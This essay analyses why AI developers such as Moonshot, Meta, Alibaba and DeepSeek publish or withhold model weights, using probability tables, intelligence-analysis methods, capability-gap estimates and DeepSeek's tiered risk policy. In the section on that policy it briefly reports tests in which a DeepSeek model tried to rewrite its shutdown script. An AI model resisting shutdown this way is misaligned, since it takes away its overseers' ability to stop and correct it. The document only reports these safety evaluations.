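The calculation treats the motives as mutually exclusive, but real companies have several at once. The 11% is the probability that rent denial was the main motive, not the probability that Moonshot wanted to hurt its rivals or that it would have kept K3 closed without that motive. A smaller motive can still be decisive, as rent denial was in the earlier invented example, even though ecosystem capture was worth more.

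An observer who cares about decisive motives needs two more judgments. Suppose rent denial is decisive in 80% of the cases where it is the main motive and in 25% of the cases where something else is. The probability that it was decisive for K3 is then:

0.11 × 0.80 + 0.89 × 0.25 ≈ 0.31

That is almost three times the original figure, and most of it comes from cases where rent denial was not the main motive. The 25% is another guess, and a better estimate would require some idea of the sales Moonshot gave up.

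The list of explanations can also be incomplete, and the five results add up to 100% whether or not it includes the right one. For instance, it leaves out Moonshot's shortage of computing capacity. If an observer added that as a sixth explanation, with probabilities of 0.3 for the remark, 0.6 for the clause and 0.5 for the report, it would receive 28% of the total, and ecosystem capture would drop from 46% to 33%.

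### Count linked evidence once

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each fact adds information that the others don't. Willison (2026) and Interconnected both describe the hosting clause in the same licence, so their articles count as one fact. Moonshot's talks with American cloud companies about sharing revenue also add little, because the clause made such talks necessary whatever the motive.

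Other links between facts are harder to notice. On the day it released the weights, Moonshot AI published the technical report, along with code for some of the systems it used to train K3. MoonEP speeds up communication between chips during training, and AgentEnv runs large numbers of practice environments for AI agents. An observer could count the code as a fourth fact and give it the same probabilities as the report. Talent and reputation would then rise to 45% and overtake ecosystem capture, at 40%.

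But the report and the code probably came from one decision to explain how Moonshot had trained the model. The code's weight as evidence therefore depends on how likely Moonshot was to release it under each motive, given that it was already publishing the report. If that probability is 0.7 for every motive, the code doesn't favor any of them. If it is 0.8 for talent and reputation and 0.6 for the rest, the code slightly favors talent and reputation.

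K3's high price raises the same problem. On its own, the price is evidence against rent denial. But a company that wants a share of its hosts' revenue has an obvious reason to keep the price high, so an observer who has already counted the clause should give the price much less weight.

### Old motives and divided companies

Yang Zhilin made his remark in March 2024, more than two years before K3. Treating it as a sign of his character that explains everything Moonshot has published since would be a basic error described in CIA's *Biases in Perception of Cause and Effect* (1999), another chapter of Heuer's book. People attribute what others do to lasting traits and give too little weight to circumstances, although they readily explain their own behaviour by their situation.

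The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) cites a political scientist who argues that Israel's military failed to expect the attack that began the 1973 Yom Kippur War partly because it relied on stereotypes about Arab armies and underestimated the pressures on Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, to fight.

Between the remark and K3, Moonshot went from selling a closed model to publishing one near the frontier, and it tightened its licence after K2. So even proof that rent denial was the main motive for K2 would justify only a somewhat higher starting probability that it was also the main motive for K3. An observer who doubts that the old remark is evidence about K3 can treat the remark as equally likely under every motive, which has the same effect as leaving it out.

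Treating the company as a single decision-maker is a related mistake. The CIA chapter says people tend to see central planning in what other governments and groups do, when the real cause may be an accident, a standard procedure or a bargain between departments. OpenAI's 2022 messages about open source showed how differently executives could think about the same proposal. At Moonshot, the researchers may have wanted the report while the people responsible for revenue wanted the hosting clause.

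If people in the company had different motives for the release, better numbers would not fix the K3 calculation. It treats all three facts as the product of one motive, so it favours a motive that explains each of them fairly well. Ecosystem capture comes first overall, even though it is the best explanation only for the clause. Rent denial best explains the remark, and talent and reputation best explain the report. The report might show only what the researchers wanted, in which case it would be weak evidence of why the managers approved the release.

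### Choose cases before knowing how they look

K3 is famous because it alarmed American companies and officials. Famous cases are a poor sample because observers forget the releases that hurt nobody. The CIA chapter adds that people overestimate how often others' actions are aimed at them. They know most about how an action affects them and infer the other side's goals from those effects, so they often assume that harm was intended.

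Coincidences make this worse. If the leading developers together launch something every two weeks, half of all open releases will fall in the week before a launch, even if nobody plans it. An observer who collects only those releases will have a long list that seem timed to undercut a rival. During the Second World War, Londoners similarly saw patterns in where German bombs fell and used them to decide where to live, but later analysis found that the clusters were close to random.

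The chapter also describes an experiment in which nurses looked at 100 cards, each representing a patient, and judged whether a symptom was related to a disease. In one version, a quarter of the cards showed both and the two were unrelated, but 18 of the 19 people who saw those cards thought there was at least a weak relationship. More than half of the participants relied only on the number of cards that showed the symptom and the disease together. None of the 86 participants across all versions realised that they also needed the other three combinations: symptom only, disease only, and neither.

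For open releases, the corresponding table would have these four cells:

| | Leaders cut prices within a month | Leaders did not |
|---|---|---|
| Months with a strong open release | Easy to remember | Easy to forget |
| Months without one | Easy to credit to something else | Nobody writes about them |

Filling in all four cells would show whether open releases tend to precede price cuts, but not what the releases were intended to do. To study intent, an observer should choose releases by a rule that ignores their effect on rivals, such as including every model above a certain size in a given year, and then ask the same questions about each.

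### Heuer's method and how it performed in a test

Intelligence agencies face much the same problem when they try to infer a foreign government's plans. Heuer's "analysis of competing hypotheses" is one of the best-known procedures for it, and American and British official handbooks recommend it. It has eight steps:

1. List the possible explanations, preferably with the help of people who think differently.
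2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each, including facts that ought to be there but are missing.
3. Draw a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and judge how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation.
4. Reconsider the explanations and remove evidence that does not help to distinguish them.
5. Try to disprove the explanations, and treat the one with the least evidence against it as the most likely.
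6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few critical items.
7. Report how likely all the explanations are.
8. Name future events that would suggest the conclusion is wrong.

Heuer mentions that an analyst can fill the table with probabilities, as in the K3 example, but analysts usually use marks such as pluses and minuses. In step 5, the minuses matter far more than the pluses, because a long list of evidence can fit almost any reasonable explanation.

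The rule discards information. Suppose an observer of K3 enters a minus wherever the probability is 0.2 or lower. Neither talent and reputation nor ecosystem capture gets a minus, rent denial gets one, and the other two motives get two each. The rule puts rent denial third, as the calculation did, but it can't rank the first two. The clause is twice as likely under ecosystem capture as under talent and reputation, but this difference is lost because neither gets a minus.

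In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. They randomly assigned half the analysts to a half-day of training in the method and told them to use it, and let the rest work however they liked.

Every analyst had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew 12 facts about him, such as his languages and whether he had a job. They also knew the size of each tribe and how common each feature was in it. If the features were independent, the correct probabilities were: Conda 46%, Dengo 31%, Bango 15% and Acanda 8%.

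The training made almost no difference to accuracy, with 36% of trained analysts and 33% of untrained analysts choosing the right tribe. Only 12% of the trained group used the sizes of the tribes, compared with 52% of the untrained group, probably because the method gives no guidance on starting probabilities.

The tribes' sizes mattered. If an analyst had combined the 12 facts perfectly but started each tribe at 25%, the Acanda would have come first with 36%, ahead of the Conda with 33%. But the Acanda were only 5% of the population, which made them the least likely answer. Equal starting points in the K3 example could mislead in the same way if some motives are much rarer than others.

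The trained analysts often departed from the method. Only five of the 25 relied solely on evidence against each tribe, as step 5 requires. Most also counted evidence in favor, which is arguably more sensible. Nine reached a conclusion that did not match their own table. None of the untrained analysts whose reasoning the researchers could check did so.

This is one small experiment, and a defender of the method could fairly object that it didn't test the method's most useful part, which is helping people think of explanations they had overlooked. The instructions named all four tribes, so participants didn't need that help. An observer of Moonshot does, as the server shortage showed. Dhami and colleagues reply that the method should have worked better on a tidy problem than on a real one, where evidence may be missing or deliberately misleading. That is reasonable for weighing evidence, but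 it doesn't address the objection about finding explanations.

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) examined the probabilities that the same analysts gave. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% in the trained group and 154% in the untrained group. The trained analysts were much better at judging which facts were useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate, though that difference could have been due to chance.

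Two simple corrections helped more than the training. The researchers first adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%, so 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% would become 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This cut the average error by 35%. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%, and averaging the answers of only two or three analysts gave most of that additional benefit.

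Two or three people can easily do the same for an open release by each filling in the table without discussing it, then averaging their results. But averaging also reduced the error of randomly generated answers by a similar amount, so much of the gain came from cancelling out extreme guesses. If the people filling in the table have all read the same alarming articles about Chinese models, their average will keep any bias they share.

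Heuer's last step, naming future signs to watch for, is useful even to someone who distrusts all of these numbers, but it takes care to do well. The 18 trained analysts who tried it named 68 signs, 27 of which could have pointed either way. An observer of Moonshot could be more specific and write down in advance that rent denial will look more likely if the company waives its hosting fee where OpenAI and Anthropic earn the most, and less likely if it raises the fee there.

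## Forecast whether laggards keep releasing near the frontier

Observers can also write down predictions about laggards in general. If companies publish their models mainly because they are behind, they should stop as they catch up. To check this, an observer needs to know how far behind each company is and what each motive would be worth to a company that had almost caught up.

### How far open models trail closed ones

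Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between January and May 2026, the best open model scored 8 points below the best closed one on average, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch also measured the gap in time, by calculating for each day how long ago the best closed model had last scored no higher than that day's best open model. The average was four months, up from three months in its earlier estimate for January 2023 to October 2025.

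The figure of four months depends on what counts as "no better". Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It treated an open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the samples. If Epoch had required the open model's main score to be higher than the closed model's, the gap would have been six months.

Estimates from autumn 2026 are similar, but they change quickly. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in July, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November. Nobody had published a better open model by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. A measurement taken soon after a big open release will therefore make the gap look smaller than usual. Mozilla, for example, reported a gap of only 5 points on Epoch's index on 1 September, five weeks after K3's weights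 came out.

Open models trail by more in computer hacking. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found in July that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for earlier open models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap at 6 to 7 months in October, when GLM-5.3 was the best open model on Epoch's hacking index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a study that found a gap of about 7 months in a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture.

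It is unclear whether the gap between open and closed models is closing. Mozilla estimated from data on the length of tasks AI models can complete that open models were about 4.4 months behind. It also found that this length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But Epoch first estimated the gap at three months and later at four, which suggests that it isn't closing.

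Unreleased closed models are one reason all these figures may be too low. Another is that open models, as Epoch notes, tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, probably because their developers work harder at improving public scores.

### Which motives survive as the stakes rise

The invented company from the earlier examples gains 145 by publishing its model. Suppose it would forgo 80 in sales while it is far behind, 120 as it gets closer and 200 near the frontier. If its gains stay the same, publishing leaves it 65 better off at first and 25 better off as it gets closer. Near the frontier, publishing would leave it 55 worse off, so it keeps the weights private.

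But the gains are unlikely to stay the same, because they measure only how much better publishing is than the company's best alternative, and a company near the frontier has better alternatives. The table gives plausible values.

| Motive | Gain while behind | Gain near the frontier | Why it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting | 30 | 10 | Papers and a famous model attract researchers anyway |
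| Research reputation | 10 | 5 | The company is already well known |
| Ecosystem capture | 60 | 25 | A small open model brings in most of the developers |
| Regulatory positioning | 5 | 5 | Depends on the law, not on the company's position |
| Belief in openness | 0 | 0 | Does not depend on the company's position |
| Rent denial | 40 | 15 | A good closed model already takes business from rivals |
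| Total | 145 | 60 | |

With gains of 60 and forgone sales of 200, the decision isn't close.

A laggard that catches up has less reason to use open releases to deny rivals their profits, because it now has more profits of its own to lose. Suppose profits are proportional to market share and an open release wipes out the same fraction of every developer's profits. A laggard with 5% of the market loses $1 for every $19 its rivals lose. If its share grows to 50%, it loses as much as they do. Only a company that has another large source of income, or cares a lot about its rivals' losses, would still accept that trade.

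Ecosystem capture is still a reason to publish small models, but a weaker reason to publish the best one. Suppose a small open model would attract developers worth 35 to the company and cost it 20 in sales. Publishing the best model as well would add 25 to the value of the ecosystem but cost the company most of its remaining sales. If those sales are worth more than 25, the company should publish only the small model and sell access to its flagship (its most capable model). Recruiting doesn't require publishing the best weights either, because researchers can still publish papers.

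The regulatory benefits of releasing a model openly depend on what lawmakers reward at the time. The European exemption for open models mostly excludes the most capable ones, so companies gain less from it as they catch up. China's draft export rules, by contrast, would give developers an automatic licence when they publish a powerful model openly, which could make publication slightly more attractive near the frontier.

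Belief in openness should last longest, but acting on it means giving up more as the company nears the frontier. In the example, the company's leaders could publish without valuing openness at all while the company was behind, but they would have to value it at more than 140 to publish near the frontier. Outside investors might not let a founder make that choice.

The increase in forgone sales from 80 to 200 is also an assumption, and it doesn't apply to every company. Nvidia would lose few sales by publishing a frontier model, because it sells chips. For a company that sells access to its models, forgone sales depend both on its distance from the leaders and on its lead over the best model customers can already get free. If a free model does work worth $30 and costs $5 to run, a company whose closed model does work worth $31 can charge at most $6, or $13 if its model does work worth $38.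 A laggard may therefore forgo a lot of sales by publishing if it is well ahead of the open models, but very little if another company has just published something similar.

Releasing a model also costs a laggard more when the market is larger. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, but that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the tasks that raised Anthropic's annual revenue above $65 billion. If so, publishing a model that was three months behind cost its developer far more in 2026 than in early 2025.

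### When openness helps a company keep its customers

A company with more to lose is not necessarily less open, although the forecast so far assumes it is. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show this mathematically in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*. In their analysis, a developer has one customer, which builds an application on the developer's AI model. In a second period, a rival developer arrives and the customer can switch.

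The customer chooses the quality of its application, Q, and pays to adapt the AI model to reach that quality. Its costs are:

first period = cQ² ÷ (1 + η₁)

second period, if it stays = cQ² ÷ [(1 + kQ₁)(1 + η₂)]

second period, if it switches = cQ² ÷ [(1 + η₁)(1 + ηᵣ)]

Here c sets the general level of costs, η₁ and η₂ are the first developer's openness in each period, ηᵣ is the rival's openness, and Q₁ is the application's quality in the first period. The number k measures how much the customer learns from using one developer's model that wouldn't help with another's.

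Openness in the first period therefore has two effects. It makes the first developer's model easier to use, and it leaves behind public tools and knowledge that make the rival's easier to use later. In the second period both developers charge the same low fee and are fully open, so the customer stays if:

kQ₁ ≥ η₁

The customer stays with the first developer if what it has learned about that developer's model is worth at least as much as the public knowledge that would help it switch.

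The first developer has three sensible strategies, which Xu and colleagues call Harvest, Defend and Dominate. In Harvest, it charges a high fee, opens the model fully and later loses the customer. In Defend, it charges a high fee but restricts openness enough to keep the customer. In Dominate, it charges a low fee so that the customer uses the model more, learns more and stays despite greater openness. The next table shows the profits for one of their illustrations, in which the customer earns 5 per unit of use, the fee is 2.5 or 0.5, c is 1 and openness is at most 1.5.

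| Learning, k | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Openness chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 7.81 | 7.31 | 5.94 | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | 7.81 | 7.92 | 7.16 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 7.81 | 8.64 | 9.00 | 1.29 |

As learning becomes more important, the developer goes from fully open to mostly closed and then back to mostly open. A company has the strongest reason to restrict openness when it has just acquired customers worth keeping, but it can be more open if its customers would find it hard to leave.

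This analysis supports part of the forecast. It shows that a company can become less open when it has future revenue to protect, even if it doesn't care about its rival's losses, so a switch from open to closed isn't evidence of earlier rent denial. But it doesn't show that catching up makes companies close their models. Xu and colleagues assume that the two AI models are about equally capable, so neither developer is a laggard in the sense used here. The rival opens fully because the analysis has no third period in which openness could hurt it.

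A more serious limitation for open weights is that the analysis assumes the developer collects its fee however open its model is. Customers can download published weights or pay another host, and losing those sales is the main cost of publishing. The analysis therefore suits decisions about documentation and tools better than decisions about weights, unless the licence requires hosts to pay the developer, as Moonshot's does.

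### What companies did as they got closer

If distance from the frontier determined whether companies published their models, they would publish those far behind and keep those close to it. The next table compares eight well-known models. The delays for the open models come from Raschka. Those for the three closed models are calculated from Epoch's scores, as the time since an earlier closed model first scored as high. The two sources use different indexes, so small differences in delay mean little.

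| Model | Released | Behind the best closed model | Weights published at or soon after release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 days | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days | Yes |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | About level | No |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus (Alibaba) | March 2026 | About 8 months | No |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | April 2026 | About 2 months | No |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 days | Yes |
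| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 days | Yes |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 days | Yes |

A model's distance from the frontier is a poor guide to whether it is open or closed. Alibaba kept one model closed even though it was about eight months behind, while Moonshot openly released one that was only two months behind. Meta released one model openly and kept another closed, though both were roughly the same distance from the frontier.

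Meta's history is the clearest problem for a simple catch-up rule. In July 2023 it published Llama 2, which scored about 13 points below GPT-4 on Epoch's index. A year later it published Llama 3.1, which was much closer to the frontier. In April 2026 it kept Muse Spark closed, although Spark was still 2.6 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro.

The sales Meta would have lost by releasing the model openly explain this better than the model's distance from the frontier does. By 2026 Meta wanted to sell access to its model, and the market was much larger than in 2024. Spark also scored about 5 points higher than GLM-5.1, the open model Zhipu released that month, so Meta could offer customers something that nobody was giving away. That lead is uncertain because the two scores' margins of error overlap. Llama 3.1 was also ahead of other open models when Meta released it openly, which suggests that the change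 in Meta's plans and in the market mattered more than the lead.

In August, Meta returned to open weights with a small model, Muse Glimmer, while keeping its flagship closed, which fits the prediction for ecosystem capture. It also promised Spark's weights, but there is no sign that it has published them. The November 2026 version of Xu and colleagues' paper still lists Spark as a model that Meta introduced without downloadable weights. Meta would give up less by publishing Spark now than in April. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 166 in October, about 11 points above Spark. If Meta publishes Spark only after it has a better model to sell, the release will be weak evidence of what Meta would do with a model at the frontier.

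xAI comes closest to following the catch-up rule. It published the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024, when it was a newcomer. Grok 4 matched OpenAI's best model at its release in July 2025, and xAI kept it closed. The next month it published an older model, Grok 2.5, which it no longer needed to sell. This costs little and lets a company say that it supports openness, so an observer should always check whether an open release is the company's current best model.

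Mistral has never had to make the same choice. Mixtral 8x22B, which it published in April 2024, scored lower on Epoch's index than GPT-4 had a year earlier. In 2025 Mistral sold its Medium models only as a service, and in October 2026 it published the much larger Large 4. That model isn't among the four highest-scoring large open models in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models*, all of which are Chinese. Mistral was behind both when it kept models closed and when it published them, so we can't infer from its record what it would do at the frontier.

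Alibaba has changed direction more than once on whether to release its best models. It published many Qwen models but kept Qwen3-Max closed in September 2025 and kept its best models closed the following spring. In April 2026, a columnist in the Taipei Times (2026) wrote that Alibaba's third closed model had raised fears that China had begun to retreat from openness. Four months later, Alibaba published the weights of Qwen 3.8-Max.

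Alibaba kept Qwen 3.6 Plus closed, and neither its distance from the frontier nor a lead over free models explains why. The model scored less than a point above Kimi K2.5, which anyone could already download. Alibaba's cloud customers may have been willing to pay for it anyway, because they already bought other services from the company. Alibaba's decision to publish its flagship in August is easier to explain. Moonshot had published K3 only weeks before, so customers had a strong free alternative and Alibaba had less to lose, and it also had developers to win back.

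Moonshot is the strongest evidence that a laggard can keep publishing as it catches up. It published both K3 and K3.1 Pro, though K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier. But Moonshot loses less revenue by publishing because its licence lets it collect money from large hosts and it has lacked the servers to meet demand by itself. K3.1 Pro was also still behind the leaders, so its release doesn't test the founder's 2024 remark about publishing a leading model.

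None of the open releases in the table matched the best closed model available on the day its weights came out. The record therefore shows that companies will publish models two or three months behind the frontier, but not what they would do with a model at the frontier. Eight famous models are also a small and unrepresentative sample.

A company that reached the frontier would probably share it with others. In October, Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first place on Epoch's index, with Google close behind. Competition among closed models already limits what their developers can charge, so a newcomer would have less profit to protect than a sole leader would. It would therefore be a little more likely to keep releasing its models openly than the example with forgone sales of 200 suggests.

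### DeepSeek's rules for its most capable models

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page document on its website, *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*, describing when it would not publish a model's weights. The document was gone the next day, as 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reported, although other people had saved copies. DeepSeek may have changed its mind, or it may only have wanted to correct something.

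DeepSeek reaffirmed that it would continue to publish open weights and committed to approving each model separately for its own online service and for download. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), approval for the online service doesn't automatically extend to download.

DeepSeek assesses four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, explains that the company asks what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. If a model is intended for download, DeepSeek tests it without its online service's filters, because people who download the weights don't get those filters.

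A provider's safeguards can make a large difference. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that DeepSeek had commissioned the safety organisation Concordia AI to evaluate an updated version of V4 Pro. According to ChinaTechNews, a DeepSeek model in Concordia's tests tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with them.

For each risk, DeepSeek compares the new model with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones, and puts it in one of three tiers. The table's last column shows what a model with similar general ability would be worth to the company.

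| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Rule for publishing weights | What the company could sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Allowed after the usual assessment | Little, because a better model is free |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the closed leaders | Needs a further risk analysis and a committee's approval | Something that nobody else gives away |
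| L3 | At least equal to the closed leaders | Forbidden unless the analysis shows an adequate safety margin, with a record kept inside the company | A model that could command frontier prices |

The committee has at least seven members from management and the safety, legal, policy and product teams, among others. It can invite outside experts, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026). The third tier also requires its approval.

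### Why safety and profit are hard to tell apart

A company worried only about safety and one worried only about profit could both adopt these tiers. If an equally dangerous model is already available for download, publishing another adds little danger, and it loses the company few sales because customers already have a free alternative. Publishing a model more capable than anything available for download could give criminals something new, and it would also give away something customers would pay for. Both concerns are greatest when the model matches the best closed models.

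If DeepSeek were mainly trying to deny rivals their profits, I would expect the opposite. A company that wanted to lower the leaders' prices would most want to publish models in the second and third tiers, because another model like those already free would hardly affect those prices. If DeepSeek applies its rules as written, it will be more cautious about the releases that would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic most. That counts somewhat against rent denial as its overriding motive, but the rule disappeared from the company's website within a day, so it is weak evidence until DeepSeek has used it.

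Waiting to see whether DeepSeek eventually publishes a withheld model won't settle the question either. Once another company publishes something as capable, DeepSeek's model falls into a lower tier and also loses much of its commercial value.

Other observations would be more useful:

- **A model that is valuable but not especially dangerous.** 赵 reports that DeepSeek ranks each risk separately and ignores a model's overall ranking. Open models are further behind in hacking than in general ability, so a DeepSeek model could match the closed leaders at office work while remaining in the first tier for cyberattacks. If it were in the first tier for the other risks too and DeepSeek still withheld it, profit would be the better explanation.
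- **What DeepSeek removes before publishing.** A company concerned about weapons could publish a version with less knowledge of biology or hacking. One concerned about sales would be more likely to remove image reading or built-in tools, as Alibaba did with Qwen 3.8-Max.
- **The price of the withheld model.** DeepSeek has usually charged very little. If it kept a frontier model off the download sites but sold it for barely more than the running cost, profit would explain little. A high price would fit the commercial explanation better, although a company can have real safety concerns and still charge a lot.
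- **Who can use the online service.** A company afraid of misuse should also restrict risky requests there, and perhaps check who is making them. One that withheld the weights but served every customer with few safeguards would be harder to believe.

Outsiders won't be able to check the safety margin for a model in the third tier if DeepSeek records it only internally. 刘 points out that we don't yet know whether companies will strictly follow their own safety rules, especially when safety conflicts with commercial interests. In DeepSeek's third tier, though, breaking the rule would mean publishing a model that the company could otherwise sell, so commercial interest supports the restriction on downloads. Safety and commercial interest are more likely to conflict over the online service.

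### Will Beijing restrict open models from 2028?

A government could stop a company from releasing open models even if the company wants to continue. Kotasthane and colleagues predict that China will gradually restrict its most capable open models, most likely from late 2028. They argue that three things have to happen first, roughly in order.

First, the hundreds of Chinese developers have to consolidate into five to eight large companies, because the government couldn't coordinate hundreds. In August 2026 they judged that this was under way. Second, foreign businesses have to become so dependent on Chinese cloud services and models that they would stay and pay if the free models stopped. They thought this was at an early stage and would take another 12 to 18 months. Third, other countries' open models have to keep American prices down enough that further Chinese releases are no longer useful.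 That hadn't happened, and they considered its timing the most uncertain.

The four months since then are too short to test a forecast for 2028, but they provide some evidence about the three conditions. The number of important Chinese developers is still near or above the top of the range. Moonshot, Tencent, DeepSeek and Zhipu made the four best large open models in Artificial Analysis' ranking, and Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, MiniMax and Xiaomi remain active.

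Dependence is harder to measure. Kotasthane and colleagues counted more than 200,000 models that others had built on Qwen, while Xu and colleagues cite a Hugging Face count of more than 150,000. Neither count measures what it would cost a business to switch, as Kotasthane and colleagues point out. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the strategy to Huawei's in telecoms, which aimed to make customers dependent on its equipment. But a company can move published weights to an American host, which it couldn't do with a Huawei network.

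The third condition is somewhat closer to being met. Mistral and Amazon have both published very large models since August. Raschka puts the best American open model, Ergo, about three months behind the best Chinese one, so customers who lost access to new Chinese models would have an alternative not far behind.

But Kotasthane and colleagues also argue that restrictions would give China bargaining power only if others needed a long time, perhaps 12 to 18 months, to replace the missing models. If replacements came within months, China would lose users and gain little. Stronger foreign open models would therefore reduce both China's need to keep publishing and what it would gain by stopping. Similarly, they argue that China never restricted solar panel exports, despite dominating the market, because its manufacturers depended on foreign sales. They think software differs because its customers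 are harder to win back and harder for rivals to take, so the forecast depends heavily on how dependent those customers become.

They also expected the restrictions to take particular forms: publishing weights six months late, requiring licences for models above some level of capability, leaving certain features out of the downloadable version, or giving friendly countries better access. The forecast concerned government restrictions, but companies decided on some similar measures much sooner than 2028. Alibaba left features out of Qwen 3.8-Max within a week of the forecast, and DeepSeek's policy would treat downloads more strictly than online access.

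The government's draft rules of October 2026 set capability thresholds but would let developers publish openly with an automatic licence, so they resemble the predicted restrictions more in form than in effect. If the final rules, or a later revision, replaced the automatic licence with a real review before late 2028, Kotasthane and colleagues would have been right about the direction of policy but would have expected the change too late. That change would also suggest that security worries can lead Beijing to restrict open models before the three commercial and strategic conditions are met.
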